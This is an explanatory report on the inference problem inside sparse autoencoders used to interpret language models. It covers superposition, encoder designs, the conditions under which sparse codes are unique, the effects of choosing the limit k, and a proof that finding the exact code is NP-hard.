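# Sparse recovery as the inference problem of sparse autoencoders

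## Activations, dictionaries and sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal states of a larger one, usually a language model, to break each state into a few parts that a person can name. It rewrites each state, a dense list of numbers, as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a large learned collection. Researchers in signal processing and statistics have long studied the problem of finding these few vectors, which they call sparse recovery. A sparse autoencoder chooses them with one matrix multiplication and a cut-off, which is very fast but gives only an approximate answer. That answer can be worse than the best available one, and the difference may mislead people who study models this way.

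### Directions in activation space

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each layer computes a vector x of d numbers, called the activation. In Pythia-70M, a small open model used in early work on sparse autoencoders, d is 512.

The individual numbers in an activation are hard to interpret. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) looked for the coordinate of the model's residual stream (the running vector to which each layer adds its output) that best represented an apostrophe. They found that this coordinate carried different information at different levels of activity. Many neurons similarly respond to several unrelated things, and researchers call them polysemantic.

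The usual way around the difficulty is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a concept corresponds to a direction in the d-dimensional space, not necessarily a coordinate axis. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) splits the hypothesis into two claims. The first is that an activation decomposes into features that can be understood independently of each other. The second is that each feature i has a fixed direction wᵢ, so features present with strengths f₁, f₂, … produce the activation f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …. The features may be complicated functions of the text, but the activation must be a linear function of their strengths.

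How much of this is true depends on what counts as a feature. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on a model trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Linear probes on the model's activations distinguished white stones from black with only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy, but distinguished "my" stones from "your" stones with 99 per cent accuracy at the fourth layer. The survey also separates a strong form of the hypothesis, that all features are linear directions, from a weak form, that some are. Several language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and one family of recurrent networks encodes token position in concentric shells. These examples count against the strong form. The weak form is consistent with them but is hard to refute with any evidence, so Lee and colleagues doubt that it should be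 called a hypothesis. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs activations as a sum of directions even when a feature is circular, and its output does not show that the feature fits this form poorly.

### Superposition

A d-dimensional space has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions. If a model represents more features than that, some of their directions must overlap, which is called superposition. Elhage and colleagues produced it by training a small network to compress five features into two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important ones on perpendicular axes and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

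Sparsity makes the trade worthwhile, since overlapping features do harm only when they are present together. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through an example with three directions in a plane at 120 degrees to each other, so that each pair has an inner product of −0.5. Suppose only feature 1 is present, with strength 1, and we estimate each feature's strength by taking the inner product of the activation with its direction. The readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and setting the negative ones to zero recovers the correct strengths exactly. If features 1 and 2 are both present with strength 1, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the same procedure finds the right features but at half their strength. If all three are present at equal strength, the directions cancel and the activation is zero, so no method can distinguish this case from an empty input.

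The number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension d, as Elhage and colleagues point out, but some overlap remains. Shi and colleagues restate a classical bound: among n vectors of length 1 in d dimensions, at least one pair has an inner product of absolute size √((n − d)/(d(n − 1))) or more. For 1,024 vectors in the 512 dimensions of Pythia-70M, this minimum is 0.03. That is small, but only vectors spread out as evenly as possible can reach it, and the usual training of a sparse autoencoder does not enforce such a spread.

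Superposition is only a well-motivated hypothesis for trained language models. Unlike in the toy experiments, the true features of large models are unknown, so researchers have to estimate them from activations.

### The autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder makes the estimate with two maps. The encoder turns an activation into a vector z of n coefficients, mostly zero:

z = s(W(x − b) + c)

The decoder turns z back into an approximation of the activation:

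reconstruction = Dz + b

Here D is the dictionary, a d-by-n matrix with n larger than d. Its columns are the learned feature directions, each of length 1. The vector z is the code, and the positions of its nonzero entries are its support. The features at those positions are the ones active on that token. The matrix W has n rows and d columns, c is a vector of n offsets, and s is a function that sets most entries to zero. The vector b shifts the origin. If we subtract it from every activation beforehand, Dz approximates x.

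Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the equations in nearly this form. Four choices of s are in common use:

- **ReLU** sets negative entries to zero and keeps the positive ones, while a penalty on the sum of the coefficients during training holds their number down.
- **JumpReLU**, from Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, keeps an entry unchanged if it exceeds a threshold learned for that feature, and otherwise sets it to zero.
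- **TopK** keeps the k largest entries for each activation.
- **BatchTopK**, from Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, keeps the largest entries across a whole training batch, k per activation on average, and switches to one fixed threshold after training.

Training adjusts W, c, D and b together to reduce the squared distance between each activation and its reconstruction. The ReLU and JumpReLU versions add a penalty for using too many features, and the other two need none because s already limits the count. Each activation uses only a small fraction of the dictionary. For GPT-2 Small, Bussmann and colleagues trained dictionaries of 3,072 to 24,576 vectors with k at 16, 32 or 64. Under BatchTopK, some activations had a single active feature and others had more than eighty.

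Gao and colleagues used up to 16 million dictionary vectors for GPT-4. When they replaced the real activations with reconstructions from the largest dictionary, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its compute. The dictionary's size also doesn't show that GPT-4 has 16 million features. Shi and colleagues warn against reading a dictionary's width as a count of features, since the researcher chooses the width and many of the vectors may overlap.

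### Learning a dictionary and computing a code

A sparse autoencoder does two jobs. Dictionary learning finds D, the set of directions used to explain every activation. Sparse approximation takes a dictionary and one activation x, and finds a few directions and their coefficients that together approximate x. The encoder does the second job. Its output is one of many possible codes for x, although training the encoder jointly with D makes it easy to treat that output as the code D implies. Once D is fixed, there is a best code for x with at most k nonzero coefficients, meaning one that reconstructs x most closely, whether or not the encoder finds it.

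O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, made the separation explicit in their experiments. In one, they supplied the true dictionary and tested only the computation of codes. In another, they supplied the true codes and tested whether an encoder could learn to predict them. In a third, they supplied neither. From here on, this report covers sparse approximation, with the dictionary fixed unless stated otherwise.

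Holding the dictionary D fixed ignores how the dictionary and the codes affect each other during training. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) write in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* that the dictionary determines which explanations are available, and the inferred codes in turn shape the updates to the dictionary. A poor encoder can therefore produce a poor dictionary, which no later improvement in the codes will repair. The classical theory of compressed sensing, which studies how to recover a sparse vector from a small number of linear measurements, also takes the measuring matrix as known. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) calls that assumption unrealistic for neural representations, where the matrix has to be learned as well. The best code for a given D may therefore not be the best overall, because D may be wrong.

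In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field looked for a set of patterns that could reproduce any small patch of a natural photograph by adding a few of them together. For each patch they ran an optimisation to find the coefficients, stopping when the objective changed by less than 1 per cent, and after every hundred patches they adjusted the patterns. The learned patterns were small oriented edges, much like those that cells in the primary visual cortex respond to. A year later, in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, Olshausen and Field observed that when the patterns overlap, the map from image to code is no longer purely linear. Solving an optimisation for every input is slow, so around 2010 machine-learning researchers turned to encoders that predict the code directly. Karol Gregor and Yann LeCun trained networks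 to approximate the output of an iterative solver, and Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey later built an autoencoder that keeps only the k largest entries of the code. According to *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026), work on superposition led AI safety researchers to import compressed sensing and dictionary learning from applied mathematics. Later, in 2023, Cunningham and colleagues, and a group at Anthropic under Trenton Bricken, trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of language models. Vafaii and colleagues, including Olshausen, have since returned to computing each code by iteration, without an encoder.

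### Reading the support

People who use a sparse autoencoder to study a model mostly look at which features are active, and seldom at the reconstruction. The features' labels also depend on when the features fire. Cunningham and colleagues collected passages on which a feature fired, had a language model describe what the passages had in common, and scored the description by how well it predicted the feature's activity on other text. One feature got the label "legal terms and court case references". If the encoder activates that feature on the wrong passages, the label will be wrong. If the label is right but the feature fires when it shouldn't on a new passage, the reader will wrongly conclude that the model is representing something legal there.

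Good reconstruction does little to ensure that a code uses the right features. Cunningham and colleagues found separate features for apostrophes in different settings, one for words like "I'll" and "they'll" and another for words like "don't" and "won't". Suppose the two dictionary vectors had unit length and an inner product of 0.95, and an activation was equal to the "I'll" vector. A code that used only the "don't" vector, with a coefficient of 0.95, would leave a squared error of 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975. It would account for about 90 per cent of the activation's squared length despite using the wrong feature.

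Gao and colleagues describe the extreme case of an autoencoder with an infinitely large dictionary and k = 1. It could reconstruct every activation perfectly by having a dictionary vector for each, but its codes would have no useful structure.

The recovered support can include features that are absent and omit features that are present. Rajamanoharan and colleagues illustrate false positives with a feature whose encoder value is low, though not always negative, when the feature is absent. ReLU lets the small positive values through, so the feature appears active on unrelated text. Misses are harder to notice. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) caution that a zero coefficient does not show that the information is missing from the activation, because another, more specialised feature may be carrying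 it. They treat reconstruction and recovery of the underlying features as separate outcomes that need separate tests. Experimenters can check the support directly on synthetic data, because they draw the true code themselves. For a language model the true code is unknown, but reconstruction error is still easy to measure.

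## The encoding problem with a limit on the number of active features

With the dictionary D fixed, and the offset b already subtracted from the activation x, the encoding problem is to

minimise ‖x − Dz‖² over all codes z with L0(z) ≤ k

Here ‖x − Dz‖² is the squared length of the residual, and L0(z) is the number of nonzero coefficients in z. Most autoencoders also require that no coefficient is negative, since functions such as ReLU and JumpReLU never output a negative number. A code that solves the problem is called an exact code for x, meaning that no other allowed code has a smaller error. An exact code still has a large error if no combination of k dictionary vectors comes close to x.

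### Three forms of the problem

A researcher can replace the limit on active features with an error tolerance and look for the code with the fewest nonzeros that stays within it. A third form adds a penalty λ for each nonzero coefficient and minimises ‖x − Dz‖² + λL0(z). TopK uses the limit, and JumpReLU training uses the penalty. Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009), in *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals*, interpret the tolerance form as noise removal. They argue that if x is a sparse sum plus noise of a known size, there is no reason to fit x more closely than the size of the noise.

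The three forms often, but not always, have the same solutions. *Relationship between the optimal solutions of least squares regularized with L0-norm* proves a partial equivalence between the limit and the penalty. The penalties divide into intervals, and within each interval the solutions are the exact codes for one k, but some values of k may have no interval. For example, if two dictionary vectors have an inner product of −0.8, all the others are perpendicular to both, and x is the sum of the two, then the smallest squared error is 0.4 with no features, 0.36 with one and 0 with two. With a penalty of λ per active feature, the totals are 0.4, 0.36 + λ and 2λ. Two features give the smallest total when λ is below 0.2 and no features do when it is above, so no penalty produces a code with one feature.

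A squared-error tolerance of 0.38 would produce one, because a single feature is enough to bring the error below it. *On optimal solutions of the constrained ℓ₀ regularization and its penalty problem* (2016) finds the same kind of mismatch in general. With noisy data, the tolerance form and the penalty form may have no solution in common, whatever the penalty weight.

### The set of allowed codes

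Mathematicians often write L0(z) as ‖z‖₀ and call it the L0 norm, but it is not a norm. A norm must double when the vector is doubled, but the number of nonzeros in a code stays the same. A coefficient of 0.001 counts as much towards the limit as a coefficient of 100. The count is flat except where it jumps, so an optimiser cannot use its gradient to find which features to drop.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) describes the set of allowed codes as a union of k-dimensional subspaces, one for each choice of k positions in the code. With four dictionary vectors and k = 2, the set consists of six planes through the origin of a four-dimensional space. If coefficients cannot be negative, only one quadrant of each plane remains. Neither set is convex, so a straight line between two allowed codes can leave the set. For example, (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1)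 each have two nonzeros, but the point halfway between them has four.

This problem is not convex, so a solution that no small change improves is not guaranteed to be the best overall. A code can be the best one on its own plane and still be much worse than a code on another plane.

### Support and coefficients

The problem splits into two parts, choosing the support and fitting the coefficients on it. Suppose someone has already chosen a support S, and let D_S be the matrix that contains only those columns of D. If the columns are linearly independent, the best coefficients are

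z_S = (D_SᵀD_S)⁻¹D_Sᵀx

This is ordinary least squares. It leaves a residual perpendicular to every chosen vector, so no adjustment of their coefficients can reduce the error further. If the autoencoder's coefficients must be nonnegative and the formula gives a negative one, the fit needs a slightly different routine, but the problem is still convex and standard software can solve it.

The work of fitting the coefficients grows roughly as dk². In Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model whose activations have 2,304 numbers, fitting 50 coefficients takes about six million multiplications, which is very little for a modern processor. All the difficulty is in choosing the support, because the number of candidates soon becomes too large to check one by one.

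### An example with four vectors

A small example shows how the choice of support can go wrong. The dictionary has four vectors of length 1 in three dimensions:

- d1 = (1, 0, 0)
- d2 = (0, 1, 0)
- d3 = (0.6, 0.6, 0.529)
- d4 = (0, 0, 1)

The activation is x = d1 + d2 = (1, 1, 0), and k = 2. For each of the six possible pairs of vectors, the table gives the least-squares coefficients, in the order of the vectors, and the resulting squared error.

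| Pair | Coefficients of either sign | Squared error | Nonnegative coefficients | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d1, d2 | 1, 1 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| d1, d3 | 0.4375, 0.9375 | 0.4375 | 0.4375, 0.9375 | 0.4375 |
| d2, d3 | 0.4375, 0.9375 | 0.4375 | 0.4375, 0.9375 | 0.4375 |
| d3, d4 | 1.667, −0.882 | 0 | 1.2, 0 | 0.56 |
| d1, d4 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| d2, d4 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |

With nonnegative coefficients, only d1 and d2 reconstruct the activation perfectly. With signed coefficients, d3 and d4 also do, because d4 can cancel the third coordinate of d3. Someone who saw only the second code would report that d3 and d4 were active and d1 and d2 were not. A code can therefore have zero reconstruction error even when all of its features are wrong.

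The exact code also depends on the limit k. With k = 1, it uses only d3, with a coefficient of 1.2 and an error of 0.56, because d3 points partly along both d1 and d2. With k = 2 and nonnegative coefficients, it does not use d3. Since the best support for one value of k need not be part of the best support for the next, algorithms that add features one at a time can miss the best support.

### Uniqueness

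Two supports can fit equally well. The sharpest condition for ruling this out uses the spark of the dictionary, which is the smallest number of its vectors that are linearly dependent. Vectors are linearly dependent if some weighted sum of them equals zero with weights that are not all zero.

If the spark is greater than 2k, no activation has two different exact representations with at most k nonzeros each. Suppose z and z′ were two such codes. Then Dz = Dz′, so D(z − z′) = 0. Because each code has at most k nonzeros, the difference z − z′ has at most 2k, and it has at least one because the codes differ. Those nonzeros are the weights of a sum of at most 2k dictionary vectors that equals zero, so the spark would be at most 2k, which contradicts the assumption.

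The converse also holds when coefficients can have either sign. If 2k or fewer vectors are dependent, we can split the sum that equals zero into two groups of at most k terms. Moving one group to the other side of the equation gives two different codes for the same activation.

In the example, any three of the four vectors are independent, but d3 = 0.6·d1 + 0.6·d2 + 0.529·d4. The spark is therefore 4, and the theorem covers only k = 1. Moving the d4 term to the left and dividing by 0.6 gives 1.667·d3 − 0.882·d4 = d1 + d2, which is the ambiguity in the table.

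The theorem does not use the signs of the coefficients. If coefficients must be nonnegative, no activation has two different exact codes with at most k = 2 features in this dictionary. The equation for d3 is the only dependency, so two exact codes for the same activation must differ by a multiple of it, and one of them has larger coefficients on d1, d2 and d4 than the other. Since the other code's coefficients are at least zero, these three larger coefficients must be positive, which exceeds the limit of two features. A different dictionary could have dependencies that allow two such codes even when coefficients are nonnegative.

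The spark can be at most d + 1. Bruckstein and colleagues note that a dictionary of independent random Gaussian numbers reaches this maximum with probability 1, so for activations of 512 numbers, every representation with up to 256 nonzeros would be unique. Finding the spark of a given dictionary means searching through its subsets, which Bruckstein and colleagues consider at least as difficult as sparse recovery itself.

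### Coherence

Coherence is much easier to compute. It is the largest absolute inner product μ between two different dictionary vectors, and it gives a lower limit on the spark. Suppose that p vectors are dependent, with c₁v₁ + … + c_p v_p = 0, and number them so that c₁ is the largest weight in absolute value. Taking the inner product of the sum with v₁ turns the first term into c₁. Each of the other p − 1 terms has a size of at most μ|c₁|, so they can cancel the first only if (p − 1)μ is at least 1. Every dependent set therefore has at least 1 + 1/μ members. Combined with the spark theorem, this makes an exact representation unique whenever

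k < (1 + 1/μ)/2

In the example, the coherence is 0.6, which comes from pairing d3 with either d1 or d2. The bound is 1.33, so again the guarantee holds only for k = 1.

This bound is often far too pessimistic, because it depends on the single worst pair. Bruckstein and colleagues tested sparse recovery with a 100-by-200 random Gaussian matrix. Its coherence was 0.424, so the bound covered only k = 1, while its spark of 101 made every code with up to 50 nonzeros unique. Two standard algorithms recovered true codes with up to 26 nonzeros, so recovery can succeed even when the coherence condition fails.

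### Restricted isometry

The restricted isometry property measures how well the dictionary keeps sparse codes apart. A dictionary has this property at order s, with constant δ, if

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every z with at most s nonzeros. If it holds at order 2k with δ below 1, two different codes with k nonzeros each cannot give the same activation, because the dictionary cannot map their difference to zero. In the example, the smallest constant at order 2 is 0.6, which is enough for k = 1. At order 4 the dictionary does map a nonzero code to zero, so no constant below 1 works and the guarantee for k = 2 fails.

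A random Gaussian dictionary has the property with high probability once the dimension d reaches a constant multiple of k·log(n/k). Because the required dimension grows only logarithmically with n, a few thousand dimensions might hold a great many features. Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that a million features with 100 active at once require about 920 dimensions, which amounts to taking the constant as 1. A linear readout would need many more. The 920 figure is only a rough guide, and a trained dictionary isn't random.

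### Noise

So far the activation has been an exact sparse sum. With noise, the search for a sparse representation is in general unstable, as Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov (2006) point out in *Stable Recovery of Sparse Overcomplete Representations in the Presence of Noise*. They prove that it becomes stable if the code is sparse enough and the dictionary vectors overlap little enough.

The restricted isometry property shows why. Suppose the true code z₀ has at most k nonzeros and reconstructs x with an error of length at most ε. The exact code z has at least as small an error, so the two reconstructions are at most 2ε apart. The difference between the codes has at most 2k nonzeros, which gives

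‖z − z₀‖² ≤ 4ε²/(1 − δ)

where δ is the constant at order 2k. Bruckstein and colleagues give a version with μ(2k − 1) in place of δ. For k = 1 in the four-vector example, both versions allow a squared distance of 10ε². With ε = 0.1, the exact code could be up to 0.32 away from the true one.

With noise, this bound limits the error in the coefficients but does not guarantee the right support, even for a favourable dictionary. The exact code must include every true feature whose coefficient is larger than the bound, because omitting one would by itself push the error above the bound. It can omit a weaker feature and use another in its place.

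### Dictionaries that autoencoders learn

It is doubtful that the dictionaries of real autoencoders meet these conditions. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) says this question is poorly understood. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) says high coherence is probably unavoidable in language models because their features are correlated and their internal structure is complicated.

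In any case, the coherence bound is too strict to cover a realistic number of active features. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) trains a dictionary of 32,768 vectors on Gemma-2-2B, for which the minimum possible coherence is about 0.020. Even a dictionary that achieved this minimum would have a guarantee only up to k = 25, while the paper's experiments suggest that about 200 active features per token is the best setting. Real dictionaries have higher coherence, and a single pair of vectors with an inner product of a third or more reduces the guarantee to k = 1.

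Such pairs are likely because larger dictionaries tend to split a general feature into several specific ones, which may point in similar directions. Suppose two unit vectors u and v have an inner product of 0.95. They are not parallel, so a code can still distinguish them when there is no noise. But the restricted isometry constant is at least 0.95, so the error bound is at least 80ε². If the activation is u itself and k = 1, an error of length 0.16 in the direction v − u is enough to make v the better choice. The squared length of that error is only 2.5 per cent of the activation's squared length.

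Random noise would rarely do this, because it spreads over all d dimensions and puts little of its length in any one direction. But the part of an activation that an autoencoder fails to reconstruct is not random. It can include features missing from the dictionary, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite work by Joshua Engels and colleagues which found that it may also be nonlinear. Such errors could fall repeatedly in the same directions and favour the same wrong features. How often this happens in practice is unknown.

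*Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) uses the average squared inner product over all pairs, which is less sensitive than coherence to a few near-duplicates and describes the typical pair better. This average cannot replace coherence in the uniqueness theorem, because a dictionary can have a low average and still contain nearly identical pairs.

Another approach is to change the language model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes work that fine-tunes a model around a fixed autoencoder so that its activations become sparse sums of dictionary vectors, and further work that trains the two together while keeping the dictionary vectors perpendicular. These changes address both inexact sparsity and coherence while largely preserving the model's performance. But the codes then describe the fine-tuned model, and may be a poor guide to the original, which was not trained to have activations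 of this form.

### Choosing k

The theorems also assume that k is known. For a language model, k is unknown and presumably varies from token to token. Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?*, describe similar variation in images, where a handwritten 1 generally takes fewer numbers to describe than a handwritten 8.

A limit that is too low can force the exact code to use a compromise, such as d3 in the four-vector example, while a limit that is too high lets the code fit noise. Suppose noise moves the activation in that example to (1, 1, 0.1). With k = 2, the exact code is still d1 + d2, with a squared error of 0.01. With k = 3, two nonnegative codes reduce the error to zero: d1 + d2 + 0.1·d4 and 0.887·d1 + 0.887·d2 + 0.189·d3. The third feature is spurious in both, and the error can't be used to choose between them.

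Finding the right limit by comparing the best codes for successive values of k is natural but takes a lot of computation. *Worst-Case Hardness of Approximation for Sparse Optimization with L0 Norm* (2016) proves that distinguishing the best solution with k nonzeros from the best one with k + 1 is computationally hard.

Designers of autoencoders have therefore tried rules that need less computation, such as BatchTopK. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, AdaptiveK sets the number of features from a learned estimate of how complex the input is. Top-AFA assumes that the true features are almost perpendicular, which is in doubt. If they are, the squared coefficients should add up to roughly the squared length of the activation, so Top-AFA adds features until the two match. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso observe that this rule seems to activate many more features than researchers usually consider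 practical.

### Training with the wrong limit

The choice of k affects the dictionary as well as the codes. Lamsiyah and colleagues report a synthetic experiment with 128 true features and a varying number of them active. TopK autoencoders recovered 98.4 per cent of the features with k = 20 but only 23.4 per cent with k = 50.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso studied the effect using artificial activations built from perpendicular features. Their smallest experiment had five features in 20 dimensions, each active on 40 per cent of inputs, so that two were active on average. One of them, the shared feature, tended to occur with each of the other four. A BatchTopK autoencoder with an average of two active features learned all five directions correctly. They then started another autoencoder at the correct solution and trained it with an average of 1.8 active features. The vectors for the other four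 features each picked up a positive component of the shared feature. When the correlation was negative, the vectors picked up a negative component. They suggest that an autoencoder trained on a language model might learn a vector for French poetry that contains a meaningless negative component of Harry Potter.

A simpler case from their proof shows why reducing the loss moves training away from the correct answer. Let f₁ and f₂ be perpendicular features that always have strength 1. f₁ is present alone on 40 per cent of inputs, both features are present on another 40 per cent, and neither is present on the rest. The autoencoder may use only one dictionary vector at a time. If it uses f₁, it reconstructs the first group perfectly but misses f₂ in the second, for an average squared error of 0.4. If it uses a vector in the direction 0.6f₁ + 0.4f₂, which matches neither feature, the error is 0.308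 in the first group and 0.077 in the second, and the average falls to 0.154.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso extend the argument to any number of perpendicular features. Whenever some inputs have more than k active features, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the average error, because tilting one of its vectors slightly towards a feature that the limit excludes reduces that error. The tilt removes error in proportion to its size and adds error only in proportion to its square, so a small enough tilt removes more than it adds.

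For an autoencoder without offsets whose encoder is the transpose of its decoder, the theorem implies a positive tilt whenever two features occur together in this way, even if they are uncorrelated. In the experiments, uncorrelated features did not mix and negatively correlated ones mixed with a negative sign. The theorem therefore establishes that the pressure exists but does not fully explain its direction. The difference may arise because the trained autoencoders had offsets, which can absorb the average strength of a feature and leave only the correlations.

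An autoencoder with the wrong dictionary can have a lower reconstruction error than one with the true dictionary. In a larger experiment with 50 features in 100 dimensions, an average of 11 were active. With a limit of five, the trained autoencoder, which learned a wrong dictionary, had a mean squared error of 2.73, against 4.88 for one with the true dictionary. A better solver would not have reduced the second error, because the true dictionary's vectors were perpendicular, and keeping the largest coefficients then gives the exact solution to the encoding problem. The wrong dictionary therefore has a lower minimum error at that limit. Researchers commonly compare autoencoders by plotting error against L0, and such a plot would have led them to reject the correct one.

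Setting the limit too high did less harm. With 18 active features, some vectors became mixtures but many remained correct, whereas with five every vector was affected. Later training also repaired the damage from a high limit more easily. An autoencoder that started with 20 active features and gradually moved to 11 still learned the right dictionary, while one that started with two and moved up to 11 kept many wrong vectors.

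The true dictionary of a language model is unknown, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso assessed L0 indirectly, using the average absolute inner product between dictionary vectors. This average should be higher if many vectors have picked up the same feature, and in the artificial data it was lowest at the correct L0. On Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, a small Meta model, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Classifiers that used a few features at a time also performed best at about that L0, across more than a hundred tasks. Most of the openly available autoencoders they checked had an L0 below 100.

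Two different measures agree, so the case against very low limits is fairly strong. The evidence that 200 is the right limit is weaker, because some of the curves are almost flat over a wide range, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the measure mainly for ruling out clearly wrong values. The best L0 also depends on the size of the dictionary. When they trained only 25 vectors on the data with 50 features, the best L0 fell from 11 to about 7.6, the average number active among the 25 most frequent features. On Gemma-2-2B with an L0 of 750, some vectors seemed to have become cleaner while others had become more mixed, which suggests that the limit was too high for some features and too low for others.

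## Why finding the exact code is NP-hard

Even with a good dictionary and the right limit k, the support still has to be found, and the direct method is to try every possible support. A dictionary of 16,384 vectors has about 3 × 10⁹⁹ supports of 32 features. A computer that tried a billion billion of them every second would need more than 10⁸¹ seconds, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old.

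A large number of candidates does not by itself make a problem hard. If the 16,384 vectors were all perpendicular, which would require activations of at least 16,384 numbers, there would be just as many supports, but each feature would reduce the error by a fixed amount, whatever else the code used. Keeping the 32 largest inner products would then give the exact code. When vectors overlap, how much a feature reduces the error depends on which others the code uses, as with d3 in the four-vector example. We need an argument other than counting to show that no shortcut exists in this case.

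### What NP-hardness means

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. Nobody has found a fast algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and finding one would prove that NP equals P, the class of problems that computers can solve quickly.

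The hardness results below assume that P and NP differ, or make stronger assumptions. Whether P equals NP was still an open question in early December 2026. On 3 December, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that he believes the two classes differ but does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime. Ten days earlier, Anthropic and, later the same day, OpenAI had released proofs that VP and VNP, algebraic counterparts of P and NP, are different. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, notes that researchers have regarded separating VP from VNP as a warm-up for P versus NP since the late 1970s.

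### The reduction from exact cover

The usual way to prove that finding the exact code is NP-hard is to rewrite every instance of a known NP-hard problem as an encoding problem. In *Variable Selection is Hard* (2014), Foster, Karloff and Thaler trace the proof for sparse approximation to Balas Natarajan (1995) and mention a similar result by Geoff Davis, Stéphane Mallat and Marco Avellaneda (1997).

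Natarajan started from the problem of exact cover by three-element sets. Given m elements, where m is a multiple of 3, and a list of sets containing three of these elements each, the problem is to decide whether some m/3 of the sets together contain every element exactly once.

In the corresponding encoding problem, the activation has one coordinate for each element, and every coordinate is 1. Each set becomes a dictionary vector with entries of 1/√3 at the positions of its three elements and zeros elsewhere, so that its length is 1. The limit is k = m/3.

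If an exact cover exists, giving each of its sets a coefficient of √3 makes every coordinate of the reconstruction 1, so the error is 0.

Now suppose that no exact cover exists. A code with at most m/3 nonzeros uses at most m/3 vectors, each with three nonzero entries. These vectors can cover all m coordinates only if no two overlap, but then their sets would form an exact cover. So at least one coordinate of the reconstruction is 0 where the activation is 1, and the squared error is at least 1 whatever the coefficients are.

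The smallest squared error is therefore 0 if an exact cover exists and at least 1 if it does not. Writing down the dictionary takes little time, so a fast algorithm for finding exact codes would also quickly solve exact cover, and with it every problem in NP.

The proof also works when coefficients must be nonnegative, because the exact cover uses only positive ones and the argument about the missing coordinate holds for either sign. It also extends to the other two forms of the problem. With any squared-error tolerance below 1, the sparsest acceptable code has m/3 nonzeros exactly when a cover exists. With a penalty of 1 per active feature, the smallest possible total of error and penalty is m/3 exactly when a cover exists, because each feature adds 1 to the total and can remove up to 3 from the error.

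Both outcomes occur in an example with six elements, k = 2, and the sets {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 4}, {3, 4, 5} and {4, 5, 6}. The error of a pair depends only on how many elements its two sets share.

| Elements shared | Coordinates not reached | Best coefficient for each vector | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.732 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.299 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.039 | 2.4 |

Only {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6} have no elements in common, so they give the exact code, with an error of 0. If we replace the last set with {2, 5, 6}, every pair overlaps and the smallest squared error rises to 1.5. We can see this at a glance with four sets, but with thousands, no known method is fast on every list.

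The dictionaries in this proof have high coherence. Two vectors have an inner product of 1/3 if their sets share one element and 2/3 if their sets share two. If any two sets overlap, the coherence guarantee of the previous section covers only k = 1, so the proof does not conflict with it.

### Approximate codes

Guaranteeing a code close to the best one is also hard, even though such a code would be good enough for most purposes. An algorithm that always came within a factor of 100 of the smallest error would have to return a code with error 0 whenever the smallest error is 0, so it would also solve exact cover. The same holds for any other factor, and *Sparse Approximation is Hard* (2011) describes the problem as NP-hard to approximate within any factor.

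Approximating the smallest error is still hard when that error is not exactly 0, and for a real activation it almost never is. We can show this by adding one more coordinate to the activation, with the value 0.01, and setting every dictionary vector to 0 there. The smallest squared error is now 0.0001 if a cover exists and at least 1.0001 if it does not, so an approximation within a factor of 10,000 would still show whether a cover exists.

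Foster and colleagues give the algorithm more freedom by letting it use more than k vectors and leave some error. It is also guaranteed that some k vectors reproduce the activation exactly. Their main theorem rules out fast algorithms that use up to k·2^(log n)^(1−δ) vectors, for any positive δ. With n = 16,384, δ = 0.5 and logarithms to base 2, that limit is about 13k, or about 430 features when k is 32. These figures are only an illustration, because the theorem describes how the difficulty grows and does not apply to any single size. The theorem also assumes more than P ≠ NP, namely that randomised algorithms cannot solve the problems in NP in slightly more than polynomial time. Foster and colleagues prove the same result when random noise is added to the activation. *Hardness and Algorithms for Robust and Sparse Optimization* (2022) proves a related result that also allows extra vectors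 and some error, but relies only on NP-hardness.

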